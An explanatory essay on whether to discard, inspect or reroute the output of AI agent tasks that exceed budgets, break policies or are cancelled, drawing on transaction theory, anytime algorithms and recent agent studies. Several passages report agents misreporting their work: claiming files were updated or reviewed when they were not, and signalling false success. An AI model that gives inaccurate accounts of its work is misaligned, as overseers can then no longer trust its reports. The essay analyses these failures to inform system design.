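# Should the output of a failed AI task be kept? Inspecting, overriding and rerouting rejected results

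## What a stopped or rejected AI task leaves behind

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, calling on tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a database. The delegator is the person or AI system that assigns the task and receives the result. Delegators usually set conditions, such as a limit on money or time, rules about what the result may contain, or a required format. If an agent breaks a condition after it has already produced something, the delegator has to decide what to do with the work. The delegator can start again from nothing (a cold restart), use the work despite the broken condition (an override), or reroute the task to another model, agent or person, with or without the failed work. People who design agent systems have to choose a default in advance. They can discard such work, return it to the delegator, or quarantine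 it, which means storing it where people can examine it but nobody can use it until someone releases it.

The problem grows as people delegate more. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) treat delegation as a transfer of the authority to carry out a task. They cite an analysis by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that found users delegated a task to its coding agent in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% that August. They also searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 accounts of agents handling delegated work badly. The largest group, 29%, concerned stopping and resources: agents that ran on without progress, cost far more than the task warranted, or quit early. Reddit complaints are a poor guide to how common each problem is (the ranking did not match what 73 experienced users reported in a survey), but they show that people often run into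 these failures.

Suppose an analyst asks an agent for a ten-section market report and sets a $5 spending limit. The software stops the agent at $5.60. By then the agent has written seven sections, and one of them contains a customer's personal data, which company rules forbid in reports.

### What survives the stop

The analyst has a partial output, which is whatever a task produced before it stopped. It is also a rejected output, a term for any work, partial or complete, that broke at least one condition. It includes the seven sections the agent wrote and the search results and database rows it gathered, some of them perhaps for the three sections it never wrote. The task also left a trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps, including its reasoning, its actions and what it observed. The customer's data is probably in the draft, the gathered material and the trajectory, so cutting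 a paragraph from the draft would not remove it.

The usefulness of what a stopped task leaves behind varies a great deal. In *Budgets*, an Anthropic tutorial, Avilla (2026) asked an agent to write a brief on a software market with a spending cap of ten cents. The agent reached the cap after eleven tool calls, nearly all of them web searches, and had written nothing, so only the search results were of value. When Avilla raised the cap, the agent continued from where it had stopped and finished the brief at a total cost of $1.83.

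Coding agents leave file edits, and these can be correct. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work on software for running AI models, tests whatever patch exists when an agent reaches the limit of 210 minutes or 350 steps, and counts it as a success if it passes. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, 147 runs of a small model reached the cap of 100 steps, and 15 of those had done the task correctly. Discarding every stopped run would throw away those correct results, about one in ten. The last version of a file also may not be the best one. *Termination Lag* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues showing that an agent can write a correct fix in the middle of a run and then lose it to its own later edits. Recovering that fix requires the trajectory or earlier copies of the file.

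The trajectory also matters because agents misreport what they did. Users complained of this in about a tenth of the instances that Mittal and colleagues collected. One user found that an agent had reported one of fifteen files as updated but left it unchanged. An agent's closing summary of a stopped run is therefore a weak substitute for the record of the run.

Deciding what to do with an agent's output does not undo its side effects, the changes it made in the outside world. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sorts tasks by how far their effects can be undone. Drafting an email or flagging a database entry is reversible, but sending the email, deleting the database or executing a financial trade is not. The paper calls for stricter controls on irreversible tasks from the start. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer in which agents run, notes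 that if budget accounting fails after an agent has acted on an outside system, the failure cannot undo the act. If the agent had emailed a section of the market report to the customer, deleting all seven sections would not recall the email.

### What the type of failure implies about the output

*SpecPath* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, groups timeouts, forbidden content and failed tests as "fixed-budget failures", though it acknowledges that a timeout can fail a nearly complete patch. This grouping is defensible for comparing agents, but a delegator reviewing the output needs to know which kind of failure occurred, because she can learn something different about the work from each.

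A **budget failure** is a task that stopped because it reached a limit on money, tokens (the units of text by which providers meter and bill language models), steps or time. The seven sections may be perfectly sound, since their cost of 5.60 dollars doesn't show a fault in them. But overspending can indicate a problem. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 coding problems and found that accuracy tended to peak at intermediate cost. In the most expensive runs, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. On that evidence, an overrun of 12% means little, but a report that cost ten times its limit would suggest that the agent was repeating work without making progress.

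If the company's privacy check runs on finished reports, it never ran on this one. Someone who sees "Stopped for overspending" may assume that the report passed every other check, when those checks were never done.

A **policy failure** is a task or output that a person or an automatic check refused because it broke a rule on content, data or permitted actions. If the rule is about content, the refusal is a judgement on the text itself, and the fault remains wherever the text is reused. Spending another 5 dollars would not fix the section that contains the customer's data. The judgement may be mistaken, and it may apply to only one section of seven. If the rule is about actions, the text may be harmless to read even though the agent broke the rule, for example by consulting a forbidden database.

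Quality and format checks are less uniform. In Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its agent-building library, a run gets its own label when no attempt produced an answer in the required format. That label can apply to a correct answer in the wrong format as well as to a wrong answer. A run without any label may also have failed. In *CURA*, 64 of the stronger agent's 71 failures ended with the agent claiming to have completed the task, and only six ended because it ran out of steps.

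Cancellation is the least informative way for a task to end. A delegator may cancel a task because she no longer needs it or because she saw it going wrong, and the output looks the same in both cases. Anthropic's library gives cancelled requests the same label as technical errors, which makes the reason harder to determine afterwards.

Budget failures are the common case in published tests, although the rate depends almost entirely on where the testers set the limit. They account for 2.4% of attempts in *SWE-Serve* and 19.3% of runs in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026). In *Codoku* (2026), which gives agents program-reasoning puzzles, 784 of 1,500 runs hit a limit, nearly always the time limit, and 8 ended because a model refused on safety grounds. Agents solving puzzles have few chances to leak private data, such as a customer's address, so the ratio of budget failures to safety refusals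 could be quite different in office work.

### Four questions inside one

"Should a company keep the output of a failed task?" sounds like one question, but it runs four together:

- Does anyone store the output?
- Can the delegator see it?
- May anyone use it?
- May software act on it without a person deciding?

Answering yes to one of the four questions does not settle the others. A platform can store a trajectory in a log that only its own engineers can open. An analyst may be allowed to read a rejected section to find out what went wrong, but not to copy from it. She may be allowed to use six sections in her own work while the mailing system is not allowed to send them to clients. The four steps also do not always happen in order, since a careless pipeline can forward a report to clients before the analyst has opened it, so that software acts on a text no delegator has seen. For the market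 report, one coherent set of answers would be to store everything, show it to the analyst, let her use six sections and block all automatic sending. The recorded decision to release, repair, reroute or destroy a rejected output is called its disposition. A disposition that answers only one of the four questions leaves the others to the software's default behavior.

The party who delegates a task may not be the one entitled to receive the result, which complicates the question of who may see the output. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for authorising agents, takes this distinction from contract law, which calls the party entitled to the performance the obligee. The analyst may have ordered the report for a sales director, and the two need not have the same access to a customer's records. The delegator may also be a machine, as Tomašev and colleagues allow for delegation from human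 to AI, from AI to AI and from AI to human. A language model has a harder time than a person setting aside a bad paragraph, since any text it reads can influence what it writes next.

### The Agent Contracts framework

The most explicit published account of how a delegated task ends comes from Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*. They open with an engineering team whose two agents fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification, ran for eleven days and produced a bill of 47,000 dollars. Their remedy is a contract with seven parts, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ):

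- I, the input the agent receives
- O, the output it owes, with a minimum quality and a format
- S, the skills and tools it may use
- R, the budget for each resource
- T, the start time and permitted duration
- Φ, the success criteria
- Ψ, the events that end the contract regardless of success

Each success criterion has a weight, and the agent fulfills the contract when the weights of the criteria it has met total at least a threshold θ. Suppose the analyst gives each of the ten sections a weight of 0.1. Seven sections would fall short if θ were 1, but if it were 0.7, the agent would have succeeded when it completed the seventh section, provided it did so within the 5 dollars. A delegator who would accept partial work can therefore set a lower θ beforehand.

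An active contract ends in exactly one of four states.

| State | Condition | The market report |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | Weights of the criteria met reach θ, within all limits | Ten acceptable sections for under 5 dollars |
| Violated | Use of any one resource reaches its budget | Halted at 5.60 dollars |
| Expired | Elapsed time exceeds the permitted duration | Still unfinished at the deadline |
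| Terminated | A cancel signal arrives | The analyst calls it off |

These definitions suit budget failures but handle policy failures badly. They have no state for a finished report that breaks a rule. If the report misses the threshold, the contract stays active until money or time runs out or someone cancels. The analyst could add "no personal data" to Φ, but it would be just one of several weighted criteria. With a weight of 0.1 and θ at 0.9, a report that met every other criterion would count as fulfilled with the customer's data still in it. The accompanying software package, *Agent Contracts*, lets developers add their own policy checks. A check that runs before a model call can block the call, but one that runs afterwards can only observe, so any text already written stays in the report.

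The definitions also leave open who gets the output of a violated contract. Ye and Tan want a single unambiguous ending so that the system can free its resources and log the result. They return leftover money to a pool that other agents can draw on, but they give no rule for leftover work. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026), an individual draft proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, at least distinguishes a task whose deadline passed with nothing delivered ("abandoned") from one whose delivery failed verification ("disputed"). But its remedies are financial, and seven sections that the agent never formally submitted would count the same as none.

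### Why agents overshoot

An agent with a 5-dollar limit may not be stopped until it has spent 5.60, because software can count the tokens used by a call to a language model only when the call returns. Ye and Tan note that a contract therefore cannot prevent a single expensive call from breaking the budget, though it can prevent the calls after it. They saw this happen in an experiment in which three agents in sequence researched, analysed and wrote up fifty topics. In one trial, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it, an overrun of 40%. Ye and Tan count the halt as enforcement working as designed, and do not say what the agent had produced.

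Smaller overruns appear in software documentation. Avilla's ten-cent session ended at twelve cents. Docker, which makes software for packaging and running programs, shows a sample record of an agent that stopped at $0.0312 against a limit of $0.0300. The record also lists the run as having passed its evaluation. When an agent makes its calls one at a time, the overrun can never exceed the cost of the last call. If the market-report agent had spent $4.90 and its next call cost $0.70, the total would be $5.60. Later calls also tend to cost more because, as Bai and colleagues describe, the agent sends its whole accumulated history back to the model at every round.

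The limit itself is usually a guess. Bai and colleagues found that runs of the same task could differ thirtyfold in tokens. Models consistently underestimated their own use, and their predictions correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best. *TokenCast* (2026) addresses this by revising its forecast while the agent works, which is some help to a delegator monitoring spending but none to one who has to set a limit beforehand. The analyst could hardly have known whether 5 dollars was a sensible price for ten sections.

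A spending cap can be strictly enforced. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets and presents a tool that reserves an estimated maximum before each call and refuses any call that might exceed the budget. The tool kept spending within the cap in all 382 live sessions. However, its default estimate ties up four to six times what the calls actually cost, and the guarantee does not cover models that bill for hidden reasoning. With such a tool, the market-report agent would have stopped before spending 5 dollars, probably with fewer than seven sections written, and the analyst would still have had an unfinished report to deal with.

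## The case for discarding the output

The analyst with seven sections of a market report and a bill for $5.60 could delete everything and order a new report if she still wants one. Discarding the output is the easiest default to explain and build. It also has a precedent in databases, which have automatically undone unfinished work for more than forty years.

### All or nothing

Suppose a bank's software moves $100 from a savings account to a current account. It has to make two changes, and if the machine fails between them, $100 has disappeared. A program that reads the balances at that moment, perhaps to calculate interest, works from a false figure and spreads the error. Databases prevent this by treating the two changes as one transaction:

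1. The software opens a transaction, and the database notes the old balances.
2. The software subtracts $100 from savings and adds $100 to the current account. Other programs cannot see either change yet.
3. If both changes succeed, the transaction commits, which makes the new balances permanent and visible.
4. If anything fails before that, the transaction aborts. The database restores the old balances from its notes, and other programs never see the half-finished transfer.

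Computer scientists call this all-or-nothing property atomicity, and they call restoring the old values rollback. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) allowed a transaction only two outcomes, committed or aborted. He pointed out that some transactions would abort even on a perfect machine, because of data-entry errors, insufficient funds, cancellation by an operator or a timeout. Agents' tasks end early for much the same reasons.

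The rule suits a bank because a half-completed transfer is worse than none. The same is true of some agent output. An agent that renames a function in only three of the five files that use it leaves a program that doesn't run. The sections of a market report depend on each other much less, so a reader can use the section on prices even if the one on regulation is missing.

Some evidence suggests that agents work better when their failed work is discarded. In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) built a data-analysis agent that works in short cycles of exploring data, running code and validating the result. Only a validated cycle changes the agent's files and memory, and the agent can retry a failed cycle up to twice. On the environment tasks in KramaBench, a benchmark for data analysis, the agent scored 90.0%, compared with 78.3% when failed cycles could also change its files and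 memory.

That comparison covers one of the benchmark's six subject areas, and scores on the same task varied considerably between runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The agent also retried with the validator's feedback on what had gone wrong, rather than starting from scratch. More importantly, the system discards only the failed cycle and keeps every earlier cycle that passed.

How much to discard therefore depends on how much work counts as one transaction. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), which describes a transaction system for agents' tools, recommends one phase of an agent's activity, which is more than a single tool call and less than an entire long workflow. If each section of the market report were a transaction that ended with a privacy check, the analyst would lose only the section with the customer's data and whatever the agent was writing when the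 money ran out. Atomicity justifies discarding unfinished or unchecked work, but it doesn't justify discarding six good sections because a seventh is bad.

### Partial work that passes for finished work

Another argument for discarding is that people and programs mistake partial work for finished work. ConnectOnion's *The pipeline that succeeded without doing the work*, an August 2026 account by the team behind a software framework for agents, describes a night when four agent jobs were due to run in sequence. The first, a LinkedIn workflow, reached its iteration limit, printed "Task incomplete" and stopped halfway. It then returned an exit code of zero, which signals success, so the scheduler marked the step green. The scheduler launched the other three jobs, which all depended on the first having finished, and by morning the log looked healthy.

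The team changed the status but kept the partial answer, which it considered useful evidence and never the problem. A run that reaches its limit now saves its session, prints any result it has, and exits with a nonzero code. Its machine-readable output gives the outcome as "max_iterations", so a scheduler can halt, alert someone or resume the session.

They were right about their own case, because deleting the partial answer would not have fixed the fault. If the software had deleted it and still returned zero, the scheduler would have launched the same three jobs, and the team would have had less to work with in the morning.

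A defender of discarding can reply that this run was accurately labelled "Task incomplete", but the scheduler did not interpret the text. ConnectOnion's *Ten minutes was not a timeout policy* (2026) describes a case from the same month in which an agent asked for two hours to run a command, but the tool silently stopped it after ten minutes. The tool returned the error as ordinary text, and the agent assumed the command had completed. Labels protect only when the next program or person acts on them. A missing file is harder to overlook, because a program that needs it will usually fail when it tries to open it.

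The label also has to come from the system that runs the agent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) concludes that an agent's own progress report is useful for diagnosis but unsafe to rely on alone when the system can establish the same facts from its own records. An iteration limit is easy to label because the system counts the iterations itself.

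Misleading reports are also a problem for a policy of discarding failed output. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, it found that 75.8% of failures were false successes, in which the agent said it was done but the database showed it was not. These runs hit no limit and fail no check at the time, so a rule that deletes failed output does not remove them.

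Output can also be correct when a run has no recorded success. ConnectOnion's *The tool finished but the turn did not* (2026) describes a coding agent that completed a project with correct files, but a later model call never returned and the run had no recorded ending. Deleting everything without a recorded success would have destroyed finished work. On this evidence, accurate status reporting provides most of the benefit people hope to get from discarding output, and deletion is a fallback for when the next program ignores the status.

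### Rules that nobody can waive

Labels are less effective when an output is rejected for breaking a policy. A company that forbids customers' data in reports wants to stop people from using that data. If an analyst can open the rejected report, read the label and send the report anyway, the policy is only a warning. Protecting the data then depends on her judgement as a deadline approaches, when she has the strongest reasons to decide that the breach is minor. Automatic deletion takes that decision away from her, so her manager can't pressure her to send the report. Anthropic likewise advises developers to discard the partial output when a model refuses partway through.

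The argument applies only partly to budgets. An agent or delegator who expects someone to accept every overrun has little reason to economise, which economists call the soft budget constraint. But going over budget doesn't make the text of a report harmful.

How much a rule protects also depends on when it is applied. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain an API key (a password for software), summarises them and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is ordinary by itself, but together they pass the key from the logs into the summary and then to everyone in the channel. The Cordon system therefore makes an agent's file changes in a private copy and holds its outgoing messages until it has checked the whole task. If the check fails, it discards the changes and cancels the messages.

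Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 workflows that each led to a violation. With no protection, all 45 violations took effect. Existing kinds of defence stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only after the damage. Cordon stopped all 45. Its developers built the workflows around the kinds of violation that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score is weak evidence that it would stop unanticipated violations. The comparison does support checking before release, since a monitor that detects a leak afterwards cannot prevent it.

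As the outage example shows, a summary can disclose a secret without repeating it word for word, which is another reason to discard a whole output. Cordon therefore tracks which results derive from which. The market report could contain a figure on late payments that the agent took from the customer's record, two sections away from the paragraph with the customer's name. If the company cannot trace where the figure came from, removing that paragraph may not be enough, and the six apparently clean sections are in doubt too.

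Even so, Cordon's own rules let a person approve a held action before its release, and each approval covers one action, one destination and one period of time. Such exceptions are hard to avoid because checks are sometimes wrong. If a privacy filter mistook a public company's name for a private customer's, automatic deletion would destroy a lawful report along with the evidence of the filter's error. A check that no one can override makes sense where it is rarely wrong, or where one wrong release would do far more harm than many wrong deletions, as with dangerous content.

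### Deleting text does not undo actions

The main objection to discarding the output is that it leaves the agent's side effects in place. Gray distinguished "protected" actions, which the system can undo, from "real" actions, which it cannot. A change to a database record is protected. His examples of real actions involved cash dispensers and airplane wings. Restoring an account's old balance does not bring back the cash a machine has already paid out. An agent's email to a customer is also a real action.

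Database researchers faced a version of this problem with long-running transactions. To keep such a transaction atomic, the database has to hold records until the transaction ends, which makes shorter transactions wait. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed writing the long transaction as a sequence of smaller ones that can interleave with other work. If the sequence cannot finish, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the part already carried out. Gray had earlier illustrated compensation with an employer who underpays an employee and corrects the mistake with a further payment.

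Mohammadi and colleagues use the example of a travel agent program that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails after the hotel and the car are reserved, the saga cancels the car and then the hotel, which may charge a fee. Compensating actions normally run in this reverse order, as arc42's *Saga pattern* explains, and they don't erase audit records or anything that other people saw in the meantime. If the agent had sent the confirmation email too early, the best available compensation would be a second email apologizing.

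To cancel the hotel, the software needs a record that the agent booked it and the reservation number. The trajectory contains both. A delegator who deletes the trajectory along with the failed output loses her means of undoing what the agent did. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems designed to undo agents' actions. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it constructs the workflow, and STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions for a dedicated agent to reverse.

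The systems that discard failed output most strictly also keep records. Cordon seals an audit record whenever it aborts a task. Sun and colleagues exclude failed attempts from their agent's memory but preserve the history of the run for audits and recovery. Gray traced the practice to bookkeeping on clay and paper, where an accountant who finds an error annotates the entry and adds a compensating one, and never alters the books. "Discarding" here means that nobody builds on the failed work, which is a separate and less drastic policy than destroying every trace of it.

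The only reliable way to handle irreversible actions is to delay them. Mohammadi and colleagues compared several methods on 500 emails that should never have been sent, because the task behind each one failed or lost its justification before it was complete. Without transactions, all 500 were sent. Saga-style compensation let 400 through, since it can't unsend an email. Restoring the agent to a saved checkpoint and replaying its steps let 200 through. Atomix, which holds each email until the whole task commits, sent none of them and still delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid ones. However, it depends on a developer having marked email as irreversible, and when the marking was wrong, 300 of the invalid emails were sent.

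Delaying irreversible actions also has a limit. If a task ends with two of them, such as a payment and an email, the system has to release one before the other. If the second fails permanently, the task is left half done, and no software at this level can finish or undo it.

### When nobody knows whether an action happened

A crash or a lost message can leave the delegator unsure whether there is anything to undo. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) give the example of a coordinating program that is allowed to make two payments and allots one each to workers A and B.

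| Event | Payments the ledger still allows | Payments made |
|---|---|---|
| A and B receive one payment each | 2 | 0 |
| B pays | 1 | 1 |
| A sends its payment request, and the reply is lost | 0 | 1 |
| The controller stops waiting, declares A dead and refunds its allotment | 1 | 1 |
| B spends the refund | 0 | 2 |
| A's original payment goes through late | 0 | 3 |

Every entry in the ledger was reasonable when the controller made it, but the workers have made three payments on an authorisation for two. The controller's error was to treat a missing confirmation as a failed payment. When it stops waiting, it can't distinguish a payment that never happened from one whose confirmation is late, and waiting longer doesn't remove the ambiguity.

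Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep the uncertain payment charged against the budget. At every moment their ledger has to satisfy

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + forfeited = issued

After A's reply is lost, one payment is spent and the other is uncertain, so B has nothing left to spend. The uncertain payment becomes available again only if the payment system proves that A's request did not take effect and never can. Without that proof, an administrator can write the allotment off, but nobody can spend it again. A later refund is no substitute, because the overspending will already have happened and the refund may fail or cost money.

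In tests of a small prototype, Zhu and Wang killed its processes nine times across ten scenarios, and an independent checker found no violation. The same checker caught a deliberately weakened version that gave refunds after a timeout. The guarantee holds only if every payment passes through a gateway that refuses duplicates and can report what happened, which many outside services do not offer. Cordon has a similar gap. When a crash interrupts an agent's commands, Cordon requires manual review because it cannot determine how far they got.

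A delegator who does a cold restart after a crash takes the same risk as with the refund in the table. The new agent has no record of the pending payment and may well make it again. She can safely discard the crashed task's draft, but she needs to keep the list of actions the agent attempted until someone has accounted for each of them.

### Where discarding is strongest

Discarding is most attractive when a new attempt costs little. Another market report would cost about $5, which is less than an hour of the analyst's time. But she would have to check the new report too, so discarding the old one saves only the extra effort of working out what it is missing or gets wrong. The new run may also stop at the same limit unless she raises it. A task is safe to repeat only if the failed run had no side effects, since restarting from scratch can send the same email twice.

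The case for discarding output is stronger when it is hard to check. A patch with a good set of tests is easy to judge, so throwing it away because the agent ran out of time would be wasteful. But if an agent reviews two hundred contracts, finding out which ones it actually read may take as long as reading them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the runs with exaggerated reports were also more likely to miss defects that the testers had planted. Having another model check the output is not dependable, because AI judges in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* took a confident closing message as evidence that the task was complete.

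The case for discarding is strongest when software consumes the output and nobody looks at it. A mailing system that receives seven sections of a report will send them to clients, even if a status field marks the report as failed, unless its developers made it check that field. Giving the system nothing is the safer default, but that only requires withholding the report from the mailing system. Deleting the analyst's copy as well does not make an accidental mailing any less likely.

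## The case for returning partial work to the delegator

An unfinished report that is withheld from the mailing system could still go to the analyst. She may waste time reading seven sections that turn out to be useless, but without them she has to pay for all ten again, including any that were already good. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have worked on a simpler version of this problem, which is what a program should return when someone interrupts it.

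### Programs that can stop early

An anytime algorithm gives an answer whenever it is stopped, and its answers improve the longer it runs. For example, a route planner for a delivery van might find a legal route within a second and spend the next few minutes shortening it, so a driver who has to leave can take the best route found so far. *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation* (2013) credits the term to Dean and Boddy's 1988 work on planning and notes that Horvitz proposed the name "flexible computation" at about the same time.

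Researchers describe such a program by its performance profile, a curve that gives the expected quality of its output at each running time. The route planner's curve rises steeply and then levels off. An ordinary program's curve stays at zero until the program finishes and then jumps to its full height, so stopping it even a second early produces no output.

*Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) summarises a distinction that Russell and Zilberstein drew in 1991 between interruptible and contract algorithms. An interruptible algorithm must be able to report its current solution at any time, while a contract algorithm is told its time limit in advance and plans around it. A contract algorithm given ten minutes may have no solution to report if someone stops it after nine. Programmers often prefer contract algorithms anyway because, as *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*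 (2020) explains, they use simpler data structures and are easier to build and maintain.

A contract algorithm can be made interruptible by running it repeatedly with longer and longer contracts, for example 1 minute, then 2, 4 and 8. Anyone who interrupts gets the result of the longest contract completed so far. The worst moment to interrupt is just before a contract ends. Just before the 8-minute contract ends, 15 minutes have passed and the best available result comes from the 4-minute contract, so the user has waited 3.75 times as long as that result needed. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) gives the general measure, the acceleration ratio of a schedule X:

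acc(X) = sup T / ℓ(X, T)

Here T is the moment of interruption, ℓ(X, T) is the length of the longest contract finished by then, and "sup" denotes the worst case over all T. The ratio approaches 4 for repeated doubling. Always having a result to hand over therefore takes extra time, but only by a bounded factor.

### Which kind an agent resembles

Whether an unfinished task leaves anything usable depends largely on the order in which the agent works. Avilla's agent did its web searches first and reached its ten-cent cap before writing anything, like a contract algorithm stopped early. The market-report agent finished each section before starting the next, so it had usable work as soon as the first section was done.

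Neither definition fits an agent exactly. A contract algorithm is given its limit in advance and can plan for it, but an agent may not know its limit. The models that Bai and colleagues tested were also poor at predicting their own token use. *BAGEN* (2026), which tests whether agents are aware of their budgets, asks them for a low and a high estimate or the answer "impossible". An agent that correctly answered "impossible" early would save most of the money, but a wrong answer would abandon a task it could have finished.

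An agent's answer can also get worse with more time, which researchers usually assume doesn't happen with an anytime algorithm. On one set of tool-calling tasks in *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, 13 of the 84 runs that had corrected an error with the help of a plan later reversed the correction. Even when the test software supplied the correction, 20 of 180 runs undid it at least once. This is another reason to return earlier saved versions along with the last one.

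AI agents can make most of their progress early in a run. In *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026), agents had up to 12 hours to build software that analyses satellite and aerial images. Across 16 runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they reached half of their final improvement after a median of 0.8 hours and 90% after 4.0 hours. Stopping such a run after four hours would typically lose only a tenth of the gain. However, these agents had an automatic score for each version, so it was always clear which was best, and no such score exists for a market report.

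Other runs stop making progress early. *Failure as a Process* (2026) studied what command-line coding agents did after an error from which they never recovered. In only 18% of these cases did the run end immediately. In the other 82%, the agent kept running without making progress. When a run stops at its spending limit, the delegator can't tell from the bill whether the agent was still improving the work or had been stuck for an hour, so she has to look at the work itself.

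She can also make the agent more interruptible from the start by asking for a rough version of all ten sections first and improvements afterwards. The agent will repeat some work, but if it stops at $5.60, she will probably have a thin report instead of one with seven full sections and three missing. Whether that is better depends on what she needs the report for.

### When inspection pays

Reading a partial output takes time, and the output may turn out to be worthless. Whether to read it depends on four quantities:

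- I, the cost of inspecting the output
- R, the cost of repairing it if it is usable
- D, the cost of redoing the task, including checking the new result
- p, the chance that the output is usable

A delegator who discards the output pays D. One who inspects it pays I in every case, then R if the output is usable and D if it isn't, so her expected cost is

I + pR + (1 − p)D

Inspection is cheaper when this sum is less than D, which simplifies to

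p(D − R) > I

The left side is the expected time saved by reusing the work, and the right side is the time needed to inspect it. Suppose the analyst needs 5 minutes to inspect the seven sections, 20 minutes to complete and correct them, and 60 minutes to produce a new report. Reuse would save her 40 minutes, so inspection is worthwhile if the chance that the sections are usable exceeds 5/40, or 12.5%. At a 50% chance, her expected time is 45 minutes instead of 60. At 5%, it is 63 minutes, so she should start a new report without inspecting the sections.

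The $5.60 appears nowhere in the rule, because she has spent it whichever option she chooses. The threshold is sensitive to the other costs:

| Inspect (minutes) | Repair | Redo | Chance of usable work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 60 | above 12.5% |
| 15 | 20 | 60 | above 37.5% |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | above 50% |
| 5 | 20 | 30 | above 50% |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | inspection never pays |

Discarding partial work suits tasks that are easy to repeat, but returning it is most valuable when the task is hard to repeat, for instance because it took an agent twelve hours or depended on data that is no longer available.

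The rule assumes a single, known repair time, but the analyst learns the repair time by inspecting the report. She will then repair the report only if that is faster than redoing it. More generally, then, the average of D − R, counted as zero whenever repair would take longer than redoing, must exceed I. Suppose that the report would take 60 minutes to redo, and that it has a 20% chance of needing 10 minutes of repair, a 30% chance of needing 40 minutes, and a 50% chance of being beyond repair. The expected saving is 0.2 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 16 minutes, well above the 5 minutes that inspection takes. Both versions of the rule assume that she judges the work correctly, and wrongly accepting a bad report would add a further loss.

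Inspection can take far longer than 5 minutes. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models from OpenAI and other companies on 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review a model's attempt. They estimated the time saved if the expert uses any attempt that beats a human's work and otherwise does the task herself. With R set to zero, the rule gives a threshold of 109/404, or 27%. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, and they estimated that using it made the work slower. By the same estimate, o4-mini, at 29.1%, roughly broke even, and GPT-5, at 39%, made the work 1.12 times faster. These results should agree with the rule because their formula is almost the same, but the review times come from real graders.

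That estimate assumes that people redo the whole task every time an attempt loses. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that the result depends heavily on this assumption. If the losing attempts took no time to fix, GPT-5 would make the work 3.56 times faster. The true figure lies between 1.12 and 3.56, depending on how much of a failed attempt people can reuse.

An unusable output can still save time on the next attempt. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) applies the same comparison to AI-written spreadsheets, adding up the time spent prompting, understanding the draft and reworking it. It allows for a user who reads the draft, discards it and starts over "informed and inspired" by it. An analyst who rejects all seven sections may still reuse their list of competitors.

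She may also let the same agent continue. To decide, she needs to know how likely a little more money is to improve the report from its present state. *Locating phase transitions in computationally hard problems* (2010) calls this a dynamic performance profile, which is the probability of reaching a particular quality after a further interval, given the current quality. An analyst who can't see the current quality can't sensibly decide whether to spend another $2.

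### How much failed work is worth saving

The value of p is the hardest to obtain. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) has the largest relevant sample, with 1,815 attempts by eight models to fix real software problems. (*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) notes that a separate system by Podivilov and colleagues has the same name.) For each of 47 tasks, Sahoo's team merged several successful trajectories into a branching map of routes to a correct solution. They then scored every other trajectory by how closely it followed one of those routes and how orderly its progress was from exploring the code to changing it to testing the change.

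Of the 679 failed attempts, 54.9% scored at least 40 out of 100, which Sahoo and colleagues call a "partial fail". They suggest that roughly half of failures are "structurally recoverable", meaning the agent followed a reasonable strategy but made a localised error. Given the analyst's times of 5, 20 and 60 minutes, inspection would easily save time at that rate. It would still break even if fewer than one in four of the partial fails were repairable.

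However, the 54.9% is best read as an estimate of how many failures are worth inspecting, because nobody tried to repair these attempts. The score measures whether an agent worked like successful agents did, and an agent can open the right files in the right order and still write a useless patch. Only tasks with at least five successful attempts were included, which leaves out the hardest ones. A delegator with a single market report also has no collection of successful runs to compare it with.

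Some GDPval evidence is more direct because experts judged the work itself. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human and asked other experts how bad its work was. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", and in 23% the new expert preferred the model's version. The experts therefore judged the losing work usable in about seven of ten ratings. These were finished deliverables that had lost a comparison, which is a much milder failure than stopping at a limit or breaking a rule.

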